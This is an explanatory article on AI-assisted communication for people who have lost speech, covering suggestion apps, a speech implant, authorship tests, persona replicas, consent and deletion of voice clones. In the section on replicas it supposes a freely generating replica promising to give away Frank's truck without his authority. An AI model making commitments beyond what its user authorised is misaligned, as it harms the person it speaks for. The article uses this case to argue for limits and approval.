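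Logging changed what Weinberg said before there was any model. He began avoiding swear words and dark jokes because he didn't want the software to learn them, and he switched back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team then removed offensive messages from the training data, partly because he doubted the model would swear at the right moment. This produced a well-behaved version of him, rather like the Jamie Preece whom the helpers presented, but Weinberg made the decision himself and could still type the swear words.

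This is one user's account, and he helped to design the app. He also types quickly on an ordinary phone keyboard, so refusing a suggestion delays him by only a few seconds. Someone who types with their eyes might accept far more than 2.3 per cent, even if they liked the suggestions no more than he did.

### Casey Harrell's speech implant

A brain–computer interface can decode the speech that a person is trying to produce, so the person doesn't have to type. Casey Harrell, who has ALS and has spoken publicly about his implant, appears in the research papers as "T15". He joined the trial in 2023 at age 45, and surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the movements of speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes his use of the implant at home over almost two years.

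When Harrell tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. Language models then find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen as he attempts them. At the end of a sentence, he can correct the words with his eyes or a cursor he controls through the implant, rate their accuracy, and choose whether to have the sentence read aloud in a voice modelled on how he sounded before ALS.

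He used the system for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and communicated 183,060 sentences, or 1.96 million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. At that rate, communicating those words took roughly 580 hours. The remaining hours include time he spent controlling his computer and time when the system was on but idle. He kept a full-time job throughout. He typed 6.3 words a minute with the head-controlled mouse he had used before, so a 30-word answer that would have taken almost five minutes now takes 32 seconds.

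Harrell rated 53.3 per cent of the sentences as completely correct and repaired another 12.9 per cent, changing about one word in eight. He left 26.1 per cent as mostly correct, meaning that at least about two-thirds of the words were right. The remaining 8 per cent or so were wrong.

He therefore let about twice as many imperfect sentences stand as he repaired. That may be sensible with family, who can guess the rest or ask. But the language models tend to produce plausible sentences, so their mistakes can read smoothly. He rated one sentence about somebody "creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct. A listener can tell that something is wrong there, but a wrong dose or date would be much harder to notice.

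The accuracy figures at home are Harrell's own ratings, because nobody else knew what he had been trying to say. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2 per cent of words right. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), an earlier report on the same implant, gives 90.2 per cent for the second day of use with the full vocabulary. Harrell came to prefer speaking silently because it took less effort, although it was less accurate. With an earlier decoder, he scored above 99 per cent at about 31 words a minute when he spoke with sound, and 96.5 per cent at about 50 words a minute when he only moved his face.

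Card and colleagues studied one man, Harrell, whose wired system was too bulky to take out of the house and took his carers about 20 minutes a day to set up. The study is still the strongest evidence that a person can have both speed and control, because Harrell could see the words before anyone heard them.

### Testing who wrote a message

The tests with sentences on a screen also show that Harrell is the author. The researchers know the sentence but don't give it to the decoder, so the decoder can match it only by using the signals from Harrell's brain. A technique called facilitated communication failed tests based on the same idea.

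In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand, wrist or arm of a person who cannot speak while that person points at letters. *Perspective*, a sympathetic account, explains that the support was meant to steady the user's movements and prevent impulsive typing, and that helpers were supposed to withdraw it as the user became more skilled. Some of the messages were fluent, but it was unclear whether the user or the helper had composed them. The helper's own opinion couldn't settle this, because people can guide another person's hand without realising it.

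A blinded test can show whether the words come from the user or the helper. The tester shows the user a picture of a key and the helper a picture of a cup, and keeps each from seeing the other's picture. If the typed word is "key", the information came from the user, and if it is "cup", it came from the helper. Any other answer, or none, proves little, since the user may be nervous or not know the word. The tester therefore needs many trials, including some in which both see the same picture. If the pair do well when the pictures match but type the helper's word when the pictures differ, nerves cannot explain the result.

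Griffiths and colleagues report that in blinded tests the messages came overwhelmingly from the helpers. Several organisations, including the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, advise against the technique or prohibit it.

Some researchers still argue that users contribute to facilitated messages. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* argues that users add their own style to the writing. But a helper might write differently with each person, so a distinctive style doesn't establish who chose the message. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, measured movement in a single case to look for the user's contribution. They acknowledge that most controlled studies had failed to confirm that users wrote the messages. Even if a user moved their own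 hand, the helper might have cued the letter.

Griffiths and colleagues see a relevant similarity between facilitated communication and a speech device whose language model is prompted by someone other than the user. They don't claim that every device with a language model has this problem. A literate person who controls the device independently can read a suggestion and reject it, whereas in facilitated communication the person needs the helper's physical support even to reject one. The comparison is most worrying for people who can't read the suggestions and for children who are still learning language. A child may not yet know what they think about something, and offering them a finished adult sentence can take away the chance to work it out.

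Developers could adapt the blinded test to their products by showing a volunteer a picture that the software can't access, having a conversation partner ask about it, and checking whether the final message describes the picture or is merely plausible. They could also plant suggestions that contradict the picture and count how often tired and rested users let them through. Finally, they could run the device with nobody using it, as Griffiths and colleagues did in effect with ChatGPT. A convincing conversation is weaker evidence of the user's part in it if the device can produce a similar one without a user.

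Frisch and colleagues also recommend that users review their own logs and rate how accurate each message was and how much control they had over it. Researchers could ask people to write things that are hard to predict, such as unusual names. The paper also suggests having software score whether the generated text preserves the intended meaning, but this needs care because a sentence the user didn't mean, such as "Jamie doesn't like him", might score quite well.

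All these tests should evaluate the product, not the person using it. A person who has to prove that their words are their own before anyone believes them is worse off than other speakers, who never have to.

### Approval, undo, marking and an off switch

The most important safeguard is that nothing is spoken until the user approves it. In Harrell's system, for example, playing a sentence aloud is a separate choice. Approval means less if the user can only pick from a short list. A device that offers three replies also needs a button for "none of these" and a quick way back to the keyboard. Weinberg's option of accepting a suggestion up to a particular word is better still, because the user can keep a useful beginning without an unwanted ending. For somebody who doesn't read, the device could first play the suggestion privately through an earphone.

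Undo works well only before the audience has heard the words. Preece performs stand-up comedy by pressing a foot pedal to play each prepared line. He sometimes pressed it twice by accident, which could skip the set-up to a joke. When the design researchers gave him a second pedal, he programmed it to stop the speech and return to the previous line. In conversation, nobody can take back a sentence that others have heard, so a device should also have a single button that plays a message such as "that came out wrong, please wait".

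The faint text in Weinberg's app showed him which words the software had suggested, but other people also read his screen, and some mistook the suggestions for his own words before he had accepted them. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Suggestions should therefore be visible only to the user until the user accepts them.

Users should be free to decide whether to tell listeners that software helped with a sentence they accepted, as other people do with spellcheckers and speechwriters. A permanent label could lead listeners to discount everything the person says, including what they typed letter by letter. This argument doesn't cover a system that answers when the user is absent, because then nobody has approved the words.

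An off switch should stop the suggestions and leave the rest of the device working, and the user must be able to reach it without help. Weinberg turned his suggestions off on a camping trip because the poor connection made them too slow. Harrell's system has separate controls for a profanity filter and for a privacy mode, which puts a red border around the screen and stops the system from saving data. Suggestions and recording need separate switches because someone might want help with spelling while they complain about a neighbour, without leaving a record of the complaint.

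One objection to all this checking is that it slows down people who already communicate slowly. Harrell selects a button on his screen by looking at it for between half a second and a second. If he had to spend one second confirming each word, a 30-word sentence would take 62 seconds instead of 32, and his rate would fall from 56 words a minute to 29. A person typing at 10 words a minute would need 210 seconds instead of 180, which is a smaller proportional loss but adds to a much longer wait. If the conversation moves on before the user has approved a sentence, the safeguard has kept them from taking part.

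Confirming a whole message once takes far less effort, and it is enough for most conversation. Users should be able to choose a lighter check for chat with friends and a stricter one for doctors, banks and anything they sign. The software shouldn't relax the checks on its own. Frisch and colleagues suggest that tired users may accept larger predictions and that a system could offer more of them as fatigue sets in. This would save effort but also increase the software's share of the words when the user is least able to check them. A tired user should be able to ask for longer suggestions or say that they will answer tomorrow.

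People can also do some of the checking in advance. In *17 Ways to Say Yes*, Pullin and Hennig (2015) proposed that users design tones of voice in private and then choose from a small set during conversation, so that finer control wouldn't slow them down. The same approach works for words. Preece approves his comedy lines before the show, and Braude did the same with his wedding vows.

Listeners can help by waiting. At Preece's request, the maker of his device added a second screen on the back that shows three moving dots while he composes a reply. Other people can see that he is about to speak, but they can't read or finish his sentence.

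Frank Dubiel's consent record needs one more line about his own speech device. He was thinking of a persona replica when he refused "software that writes words as Frank", but a therapist who took this literally would also have to switch off word prediction. The therapist should ask him separately about single words, expanded abbreviations and whole replies, and show him each one on the device. The therapist should also make sure he can change the settings himself, including after he can no longer use his hand.

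## Setting limits on a replica that writes its own words

Frank Dubiel can delete a suggested reply on his tablet before anyone hears it. He could not do that if a persona replica answered his daughter Nina while he slept, and he would learn what it had told her only from the log or from her.

Frank's permission for a voice clone doesn't cover a replica that writes its own words. When he agreed to the clone, he knew that he or Carol would supply every sentence. Nobody can tell him beforehand what a persona replica will say. Binker Cosen (2026), in *Illusions of Control*, notes that it may also speak on topics the person never addressed. Binker Cosen, a lawyer, built a replica within days and arranged for it to step in when a planned phone call interrupted a talk on deepfakes. This use was fairly safe because Binker Cosen had chosen the subject and the moment.

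People let others speak for them without checking each sentence, for example when they appoint a spokesperson, but they also tell the spokesperson which subjects to avoid. A replica needs similar limits.

Frank has so far refused a persona replica. Suppose he reconsiders at his February review, because apprentices at the bus garage keep sending him questions about brakes and typing the answers wears him out. He would first have to choose a design.

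### Four designs and one question

| Design | Where the words come from | When the person can correct them |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers | The person speaks or types each answer in advance | Before anyone hears them |
| Retrieved passages | Software finds passages in the person's letters or messages and shows them unchanged | Beforehand if the person checks the archive, otherwise after somebody has read them |
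| Drafts awaiting approval | A language model writes a reply, which the person accepts, edits or rejects | Before anyone else sees them |
| Free generation | A language model writes the reply and sends it at once | Only afterwards, if the person finds out |

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *Beloved Afterlives* that recorded answers and retrieved excerpts are easy to trace to what the person supplied. A draft may have no such source, but it becomes Frank's own statement once he approves it. Products don't always fit their makers' labels. If a provider feeds Frank's messages to a model that then writes freely, the product uses retrieval, but its replies still belong in the last row.

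Suppose Nina asks, "Dad, can I have your truck?" In 2023 Frank wrote to his brother Ray that she should have it once he stopped driving. Carol now needs the truck to carry his wheelchair, and none of his messages mention that.

With recorded answers, the software plays the closest match, perhaps Frank's story about buying the truck, which is in his own words but doesn't answer Nina. Worse, if Frank once recorded "Sure, honey, go ahead" in reply to something else, playing it could make him appear to give the truck away. The software should therefore show Nina the question he was answering, and play nothing if no recording fits.

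A retrieval system finds the 2023 message. Frank did write it, but to somebody else and before he was ill, so it may not settle the matter as it seems to. If the system shows the date and recipient beside it, Nina has reason to ask him again. Frank could attach a note about the wheelchair, but only if he remembered that the message existed.

A model that drafts replies might produce "Of course, it's yours. Come and get it on Saturday." Frank deletes this and types "Ask Mom." If he is asleep, Nina has to wait for a reply.

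If the replica can write freely, Nina immediately gets the cheerful version of the reply, possibly in Frank's voice, and turns up on Saturday. Frank then has to disappoint her over a promise he never made.

Approving drafts is the best of these for personal questions, but it takes effort. Suppose Frank receives 40 questions a day, takes nine seconds to read each 30-word draft and rewrites a quarter of them at 10 words a minute. He would spend 6 minutes reading and 30 minutes typing, compared with two hours if he typed every answer himself. That may be manageable if only his family and a few apprentices are asking. At the same rates, 1,000 questions would take him 15 hours.

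### How closely replicas match people

Whether Frank could risk free generation depends partly on how often the model would answer as he would. Researchers have mostly tested this with surveys. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Software interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for around two hours each. The team then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer as that person on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

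People don't answer surveys consistently, so even a perfect copy of someone's answers would disagree with that person later. The team therefore asked everyone the same questions again after two weeks and compared the replica's accuracy with the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the replica matches) / (share of answers the person repeats).

A score of 1 means the replica matches the person's first answers as well as the person does when asked again two weeks later. The 2024 version of the study reported 85 per cent.

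A revised version, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the figures behind the ratio. Participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers. Replicas built from both the interview and other survey answers matched 72.8 per cent, or about 92 per cent when normalised. Choosing the most common answer to every question, which uses no information about the individual, matched 59.3 per cent, or about 75 per cent when normalised. The ratio also does not show some clear mistakes. People changed 20.5 per cent of their answers and the replicas missed 27.2 per cent, so on at least 6.7 per cent of questions the person gave the same answer twice and the replica gave a different one.

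A good normalised score may not carry over to new subjects. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used replicas built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Replicas of this kind had scored 88 per cent after normalisation in an earlier test. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, on subjects including hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods.

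Each answer was scored by its distance from the person's own, so a 6 where the person had chosen 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. The replicas averaged 0.748. Random answers averaged 0.629, and a model given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, so the hundreds of other answers added almost nothing on this measure. Those answers helped somewhat more in predicting who would score higher than whom, but the correlation between replicas and people was still only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic version.

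Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit from personal detail, since their demographic replicas matched only 60.4 per cent of answers. Their newer model may explain part of the difference. Their interviews also overlapped with the survey. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A replica of Frank would probably be most reliable on subjects close to those he had already discussed.

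Personal detail did not help replicas predict how participants would play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone or entrust to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for replicas given interviews and surveys, 0.27 for those given demographic facts and 0.28 for a guess at the group average. These results are a good reason not to let a replica decide what happens to Frank's truck.

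Ordinary writing may be a poorer source for a replica than a long interview. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave several older models people's Facebook posts and had the models complete a 60-question personality test as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the results. The models often gave people with extreme scores answers close to the middle, so a replica may make an unusual person seem more ordinary.

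In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a replica could pass for a member of their team in conversation. They built it from ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with two hidden partners and guessed which was the real person. They chose the replica over a human friend imitating the team member in 7 of 10 rounds, and the team member over the replica in 13 of 20. Chance could easily have produced either result. The players also discussed invented problems, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so the game could not show whether the replica's answers would match the team member's views on anything important.

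Close friends may be harder to fool than strangers. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers chose simulated replies about as often as a person's real ones or more often, but seven acquaintances preferred the real ones. Frank should ask Carol or Ray to test his replica, since a stranger could judge only whether it sounded human.

### Predicting an answer and endorsing a statement

Even a replica that predicted Frank's opinions perfectly could say things he would never say. He may well think that Ray drinks too much, for example, but he would be furious if the replica told Ray so.

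Survey questions also leave out most of what makes a statement someone's own. Participants pick from a list, whereas a replica chooses the wording, the reasons and the degree of confidence. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in Britain build agents to represent their views on household energy. Each participant corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own and refined the description where necessary. Afterwards, ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

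Fell then gave the people and their agents new scenarios. Some agents took the same side as their person every time, while others almost never did. No agent chose "neither", although some people did. One participant opposed a proposal because a sick child might be unable to get warm. That person's agent supported it, provided there were "strong transparency and safeguards". Fell's sample is too small to show how common such mismatches are, but it shows that someone can inspect and correct an agent, be satisfied with it, and still have an agent that disagrees with them.

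People may also approve a statement because it has persuaded them. Some of Fell's participants thought the agent's answer was better than their own, and a few changed their minds to match it. In *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), people talked to chatbot clones of themselves. Many felt the clone's recommendations resembled their own behaviour, which made them more receptive to its advice. Others were unconvinced, and one said that talking to the clone "doesn't make me feel seen or heard". *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) cites a warning from earlier research that AI clones could fragment people's sense of identity or make them unhealthily dependent.

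Frank could avoid some of this influence by writing his own answer to each test question before he looked at the replica's. He should use questions from the people who will talk to it, and reject any reply he wouldn't put his name to, even if he agrees with its conclusion. If he rejects none of *n* replies, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After sixty acceptable replies, the rate could therefore still be 5 per cent, or two bad replies a day if the replica answered 40 questions. The test would also be weak evidence about kinds of question he hadn't tried.

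### Whether a replica can stand in for someone

Philosophers have debated when it is acceptable to make an AI copy of a real person, which some of them call a digital duplicate. In 2024 John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed that making and using one is permissible under five conditions:

- The person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
- It does at least some good.
- People who interact with it know what it is.
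- Somebody has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
- The situation doesn't call for the real person.

Danaher and Nyholm argue that a duplicate is acceptable if it meets all five conditions, and they allow that one might sometimes be acceptable without meeting them all. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* proposes backing the conditions with enforceable legal rights and robust data systems.

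Frank's replica could meet the first three conditions and still promise to give away the truck. He agreed to the replica, it saves him effort, and Nina knows it is software. Only the last two conditions could rule out the promise, and they are the vaguest. Danaher and Nyholm expect reducing the risks to be the hardest condition to meet in practice, largely because digital files are easy to copy and share. But a single replica on a secure server could still make this promise.

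Their final condition is more helpful here. In their example, someone too busy to chat with their spouse sends a duplicate to do it every evening, which defeats the purpose of the conversation. By the same reasoning, Nina should probably hear about the truck from her father himself, though an apprentice doesn't need him personally for a question about brake pads. Danaher and Nyholm accept that cultures differ about when someone must be present and that expectations may change, so families will have to settle some of this themselves.

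Research on mimetic models, which imitate one individual, began with models limited to a single domain. *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025), a paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), quotes the 2022 definition by McIlroy-Young and colleagues. Under that definition, a mimetic model learns from one person's data "in a given domain" and simulates that person's behaviour in new situations from the same domain. Researchers have built such models of individual chess players. The rules of chess define every possible move, and a researcher can compare the model's moves with the player's.

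Bukingolts replaces the domain with a medium, such as text or speech. That suits current software, which can write about anything, but it removes the limit on subject matter that made the imitation easy to test. Frank could restore a limit by restricting his replica to the subject of brakes.

Bukingolts also distinguishes the operator who runs the system, the target it imitates and the audience. If Nina made a replica of Frank for herself alone, she would be both operator and audience, and Bukingolts would call the impersonation "contained". The term describes who hears the replica, and a contained replica can still do harm. Frank could lose his truck if Nina believed what she heard.

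In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) ask whether a replica could be an extension of the person. They build on the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, meaning the links of memory, belief, desire and character between a person's earlier and later selves. These links can be strong or weak, so a replica might continue a "sliver" of someone.

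That depends on whether the links require conscious experience, which Karpus and Strasser leave open. If they do, no part of the person continues in a replica without consciousness, but the replica can still pass the person's beliefs on to others, as a book does. Unlike a book, which contains only its author's words, a chatbot also interprets what the author might have meant.

If a replica does extend a person, Karpus and Strasser argue, the person gains a claim to what it produces and also takes on responsibility for it. They find it repugnant that this might lead people to hold the victim of an unauthorised replica partly responsible just because it was a good likeness. Tying responsibility to authorisation avoids this. A lawyer can make an agreement for a client because the client has authorised it, and even a perfect lookalike couldn't do so without that authority. However closely a replica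 resembled Frank, it should have only the authority he had given it. The company that built it should be responsible for any failure to keep it within those limits.

### Topic, audience and authority

A list of topics the replica may discuss is safer than a list of topics it may not, because Frank can't foresee every bad subject. He might allow brakes, diesel engines and his stories about the garage. But software that sorts questions by subject could treat Nina's request for the truck as a question about vehicles, so Frank also needs to limit what the replica may do. It could explain a repair or tell a story, but not promise, agree, give permission or spend money.

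Some people will want replicas with more authority. Tech Policy Press mentions AI replicas that negotiate on a person's behalf. At first, all of Fell's participants preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with their explicit permission, though some could imagine allowing it more independence once they trusted it. They later felt confident in agents that sometimes disagreed with them, which suggests that trust alone is a poor reason to drop the permission step. When a request exceeds its authority, the replica should decline, forward the question to Frank and tell the other person it has done so.

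Expertise doesn't make free generation safe either. An apprentice who follows an invented instruction about air brakes could endanger bus passengers. Frank could avoid free generation entirely by using recorded answers for family stories, retrieved repair notes for the apprentices and drafts for anything personal.

Limiting the audience means deciding who can log in and which sources each person's replies may draw on. Frank's conversations with Ray include remarks about Nina that Frank never meant her to read, as well as Ray's own messages. Wellyanto and colleagues note that when one company let its assistant connect to users' message archives, the strongest public objection was on behalf of the users' correspondents, who had never agreed. Giving each audience a separate archive is safer than relying on a model to withhold private material.

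The agreement behind DigiDan, a replica of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, barred third parties from using the replica and did not allow it to outlive him. Strasser and her collaborators made DigiDan with Dennett's consent by training GPT-3 on his writing, and deleted it after he died. Karpus and Strasser report that experts found it hard to tell DigiDan's answers from Dennett's, and that people who weren't philosophers did no better than chance.

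### Updating and expiry

A replica can become less accurate even if nobody alters it, because the person it copies changes. Brunet (2026) observes in *Identity from the Outside* that a developer can copy someone's state at one moment, but the copy and the person then change independently. Adding new material doesn't fully solve the problem. If Frank writes a note about the wheelchair, the archive will contain two conflicting statements about the truck, and a search may still rank the older one first. Each source should have a date, and Frank should be able to mark it as no longer his view. He doesn't need to delete it, because it is still a true record of what he once thought.

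The provider can also change the replica by switching to a different language model. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 distorted people's survey answers in different ways. Frank should therefore repeat his test questions after each switch, before anyone else uses the new version.

Brunet also describes a "delegate", a partial clone that performs a limited task for a limited time. Frank's replica for the apprentices could stop at the end of their training year unless he renewed it. Stopping by default would be dangerous for a voice clone that someone relies on to speak, but it is much safer for a persona replica, because Frank would still have his speech device and the apprentices could ask another mechanic. Replicas that predict treatment choices and chatbots that represent the dead need further rules, since the person may no longer be able to correct or renew them.

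### What an AI label tells the listener

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets two duties that bear on persona replicas. Providers must ensure that people are told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. According to Binker Cosen, the Act's definition of a deepfake includes AI-made media that imitates a real person closely enough to pass for genuine. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for both duties.

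If Frank lived in Dublin, the first duty would cover a text chat between Nina and his replica. The second would probably cover a realistic recording that a company made with his voice, but it would not cover one that Nina made for purely personal reasons and played to a friend.

Nina can learn from an "AI-generated" label that software produced the words, but not whether Frank authorised the replica, whether he read the reply, or which of his words it relied on. Customers may not find this information elsewhere. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public documents of 93 memorial, persona and related products, and found only limited information about consent or authority for 82 of the products.

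Karpus and Strasser recommend telling listeners that a replica is only a partial extension of the person and may produce statements very different from theirs. They also recommend disclosing how strongly the two are connected, though they admit this is hard to determine. A normalised score of 92 per cent would be misleading to Nina, because it is an average over survey questions and she wants to know about one reply. A notice such as "Software wrote this from Frank's messages up to 2023. Frank has not read it" would help her more.

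Recorded answers should appear with their date and the original question, and retrieved passages with their date and recipient. Frank should be able to send a draft he has approved without a label, as he can with a suggestion he accepts on his speech device. When the replica writes freely, the notice should stay on screen throughout the conversation. If the replica speaks aloud, a different voice should read the notice, because Nina may mistake a notice in her father's voice for one of his jokes.

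## Withdrawing consent and deleting a replica

Frank Dubiel has left undecided the line in his consent record about deleting his voice clone. "Stop using my voice" would be an ambiguous answer. He may want the clone to produce no new speech. He may object to one use, such as Carol ringing the pharmacy in his voice, or want to end one person's access after a quarrel. He may want the provider to stop training its models on his recordings, or to stop storing them. Or he may want people to stop playing audio that the clone has already made.

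Each of these needs its own step. If Frank deletes the clone, Nina still has the birthday message on her phone. If he switches off training, the clone still works. If he changes the password to lock somebody out, the provider keeps every file it had.

### What there is to delete

Suppose that by February, Frank's provider stores his voice replica on its servers and has also let him download it to his tablet and phone so that he can talk without an internet connection. He has exported some messages for Carol and Nina.

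| Item | Where it is | Does closing the provider account remove it? | What Frank still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | His computer, and perhaps the union's website | No | Decide whether to keep them, and ask the union about its copy |
| Uploaded audio | The provider's servers | Usually, but perhaps not at once | Ask for deletion and a date |
| Speaker embedding or fine-tuned model | The provider's servers | Usually, but perhaps not at once | Delete the voice before closing the account |
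| Downloaded voice | His tablet and phone | No | Delete it on each device |
| Exported messages | Phones belonging to Frank, Carol and Nina | No | Ask people to delete them |
| The provider's backups | The provider or its hosting company | Only later, when the company overwrites them | Ask how long that takes |
| Frank's own backups | A drive at home or an online storage account | No | Find them and delete the voice files |

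Closing an account removes at most the files that the provider controls, and it may not remove all of those. The *Data Deletion Policy* of Zyka, an AI content service, states that closing an account stops billing and access but may leave some data in place. A customer who wants the remaining data deleted has to request that as well. Zyka then typically clears its backups within 30 days and emails the customer when it has finished.

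On an Apple device, the owner deletes a personal voice in the accessibility settings. This also deletes the recordings, according to Apple's *Create a Personal Voice on your iPhone, iPad or Mac*, so anyone who wants to keep them needs to save them elsewhere first.

The company that makes Frank's app may not be the one that stores his voice. Vocalize's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says that the app creates its customers' voice clones under its own account with another company, Fish Audio. ElevenLabs tells people who use its voices through a business customer to take privacy questions to that business. A patient whose speech app works this way should write to the app's maker and ask it to confirm that the company storing the voice has deleted it too.

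A persona replica also includes an archive of letters and messages, and logs of what people asked it. If the replica works by retrieval, deleting a letter from the archive stops the software from finding it. If the provider fine-tuned a model on the letter, deleting the file doesn't remove the letter's influence on the model, and the provider may have to retrain the model without it.

### Consent that rests on a promise

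Binker Cosen argues that people who withdraw consent mostly have to take the provider's word for what happens next. The argument starts from a definition of a digital replica as a "persistent, reusable digital system" tied to a specific person, which can produce speech, images or behaviour recognisable as theirs "without contemporaneous human performance". The definition doesn't require deception, so it covers a clone that somebody made willingly and uses openly. Because the system persists, it can still exist after the person who agreed to it has changed their mind.

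Providers tend to ask for consent most carefully at the start, when the customer may have to read a statement aloud. After that, the provider's design determines which permissions the customer can withdraw. Someone may want to keep a replica but stop the provider from training other models on their recordings. Binker Cosen writes that in many cases they have to accept both uses or leave the service. A lecturer could leave and record her own videos again, but a patient who speaks through the clone would have to give up that voice to protect his recordings.

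Deletion has a similar weakness. When providers promise deletion, they usually mean deleting the model in the customer's account. It isn't always clear whether other models still reflect training on the recordings, and customers cannot inspect those models. Customers who sue may need the company's internal records to prove their case, but they usually have to defeat a motion to dismiss before they can get those records. Binker Cosen concludes that revocable consent operates "less as a technical guarantee than as a promise".

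This is most convincing about training and backups, which customers cannot see. Frank can check some other things himself by looking for the voice in his account, trying to make it speak on each device and asking the provider for a copy of the data it holds about him. Descript's *Data retention policy* promises permanent deletion from the company's servers and mentions an independent audit of its controls. Such an audit helps a little, but it tests a company's general procedures, so it can't confirm that the company deleted Frank's voice.

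Not every service makes the choice all-or-nothing, either. ElevenLabs lets customers turn off training separately from the clone. Its help page promises this only for new data, but its terms for customers outside Europe promise to stop using a customer's content to improve services, which would seem to include recordings already on its servers. Neither promise undoes training that has already happened.

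A Californian bill would require large online platforms to give users a way to revoke access to replicas made with the platforms' tools, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Digital Dignity Act* (2026). As the committee described it in April 2026, the bill would not cover a small company that makes a speech app.

### What providers' terms allow

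Listnr, which offers synthetic voices, keeps uploaded audio for 30 days and generated audio for 90 days, according to a 2025 copy of its *Privacy Policy*. It keeps a voice model until the customer requests deletion or closes the account. A therapist can use a schedule like this to fill in an inventory without writing to the company.

Fablely is an app that reads stories in a cloned voice. Its *Voice & Biometric Privacy Notice* promises to delete the voice model within seven days of a request. Fablely also deletes the model automatically 12 months after the customer last logs in. Automatic deletion is sensible for bedtime stories, but it would be dangerous on a speech device, because a patient might talk through a clone every day for a year without logging in to a website.

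ElevenLabs may keep voice data for up to three years, so a customer who wants it removed sooner should request deletion rather than just stop using the service. Proof of consent can be kept even longer. Kyutai keeps donors' verification sentences and voice recordings for 15 years so it can show that each recording came from the donor.

Customers can permanently delete an ElevenLabs clone themselves, except that only support staff can delete a professional clone that has not passed the voice check, according to ElevenLabs' *How do I delete voices from My Voices?* People who have lost their speech are especially likely to fail that check, so they may upload old recordings and end up with a clone they can't use and need help to delete. The terms that apply outside Europe don't explain how the company's perpetual licence fits with the customer's ability to delete a voice model.

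Withdrawal is slowest for people who have shared their voice with strangers. Speakers in the ElevenLabs voice library can agree to a notice period of three months to two years (ElevenLabs, *What is a notice period?*), and the company pays more for a longer one. The *Voice Library Addendum* (2026) lets speakers lengthen the period later but not shorten it. Suppose a narrator chose two years and withdraws on 1 March 2027. New customers can't find her voice after that day, but those who had already saved it can generate new speech until 1 March 2029, even if she closes her account. After the period ends, they can still keep the audio they made. She can't delete the voice until then, and sharing it again restarts the notice period. A speaker without a notice period can withdraw immediately.

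Customers usually cannot move a clone to another provider. Binker Cosen says they can generally export the finished audio but not the model that produces it, and Vocalize's policy rules out exporting the model. Popular Science's *How to clone your voice on your iPhone or Mac* notes that Apple lets users export their recordings. These may be more useful, since another company can build a new clone from them. Customers of persona products may struggle even to learn the terms, judging by the products Shi and DiFranzo examined.

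### Withdrawal and erasure in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people withdraw consent at any time, and companies must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make a company's earlier use of the data unlawful. It stops only the uses that rely on consent, and the law allows companies to use data on other grounds.

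ElevenLabs's privacy policy, updated on 24 November 2026, lists several legal grounds for using personal data. The company relies on its contract with the customer or its own "legitimate interests" to provide its services, and also on consent when it checks that a voice belongs to the customer. It relies on legitimate interests to develop its AI models, or on consent where the law requires it. If a patient in Dublin wrote only "I withdraw my consent", the company might stop the voice check but continue much of the rest. She should also object to the training, end the contract and ask for erasure. When someone objects to a use based on legitimate interests, the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons that override theirs or needs the data for a legal claim.

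The right to erasure applies, for example, when a company no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. It must also tell the companies it shared the data with about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

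The right to erasure has exceptions. A company can keep data that it needs to meet a legal duty or defend itself in court, which might justify keeping a consent recording after the clone is deleted. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, so it wouldn't require a daughter to delete a birthday message. Lawyers disagree about when a general model trained on somebody's recordings still contains personal data that the company could be made to erase.

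A contract can't remove these rights, and ElevenLabs' European terms make the company's licence subject to the law. The voice library addendum also leaves privacy rights intact, so a European narrator might argue that her right to erasure overrides a two-year notice period. The GDPR's right to move data to another company covers data the person provided, which includes her recordings but probably not the model the company built from them.

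### Why a deleted voice can come back

Deleting Frank's clone removes the embedding of his voice, but the general speech model can calculate a new one from any sample of his voice. Somebody with a few seconds of audio from his union speech could make another clone an hour later.

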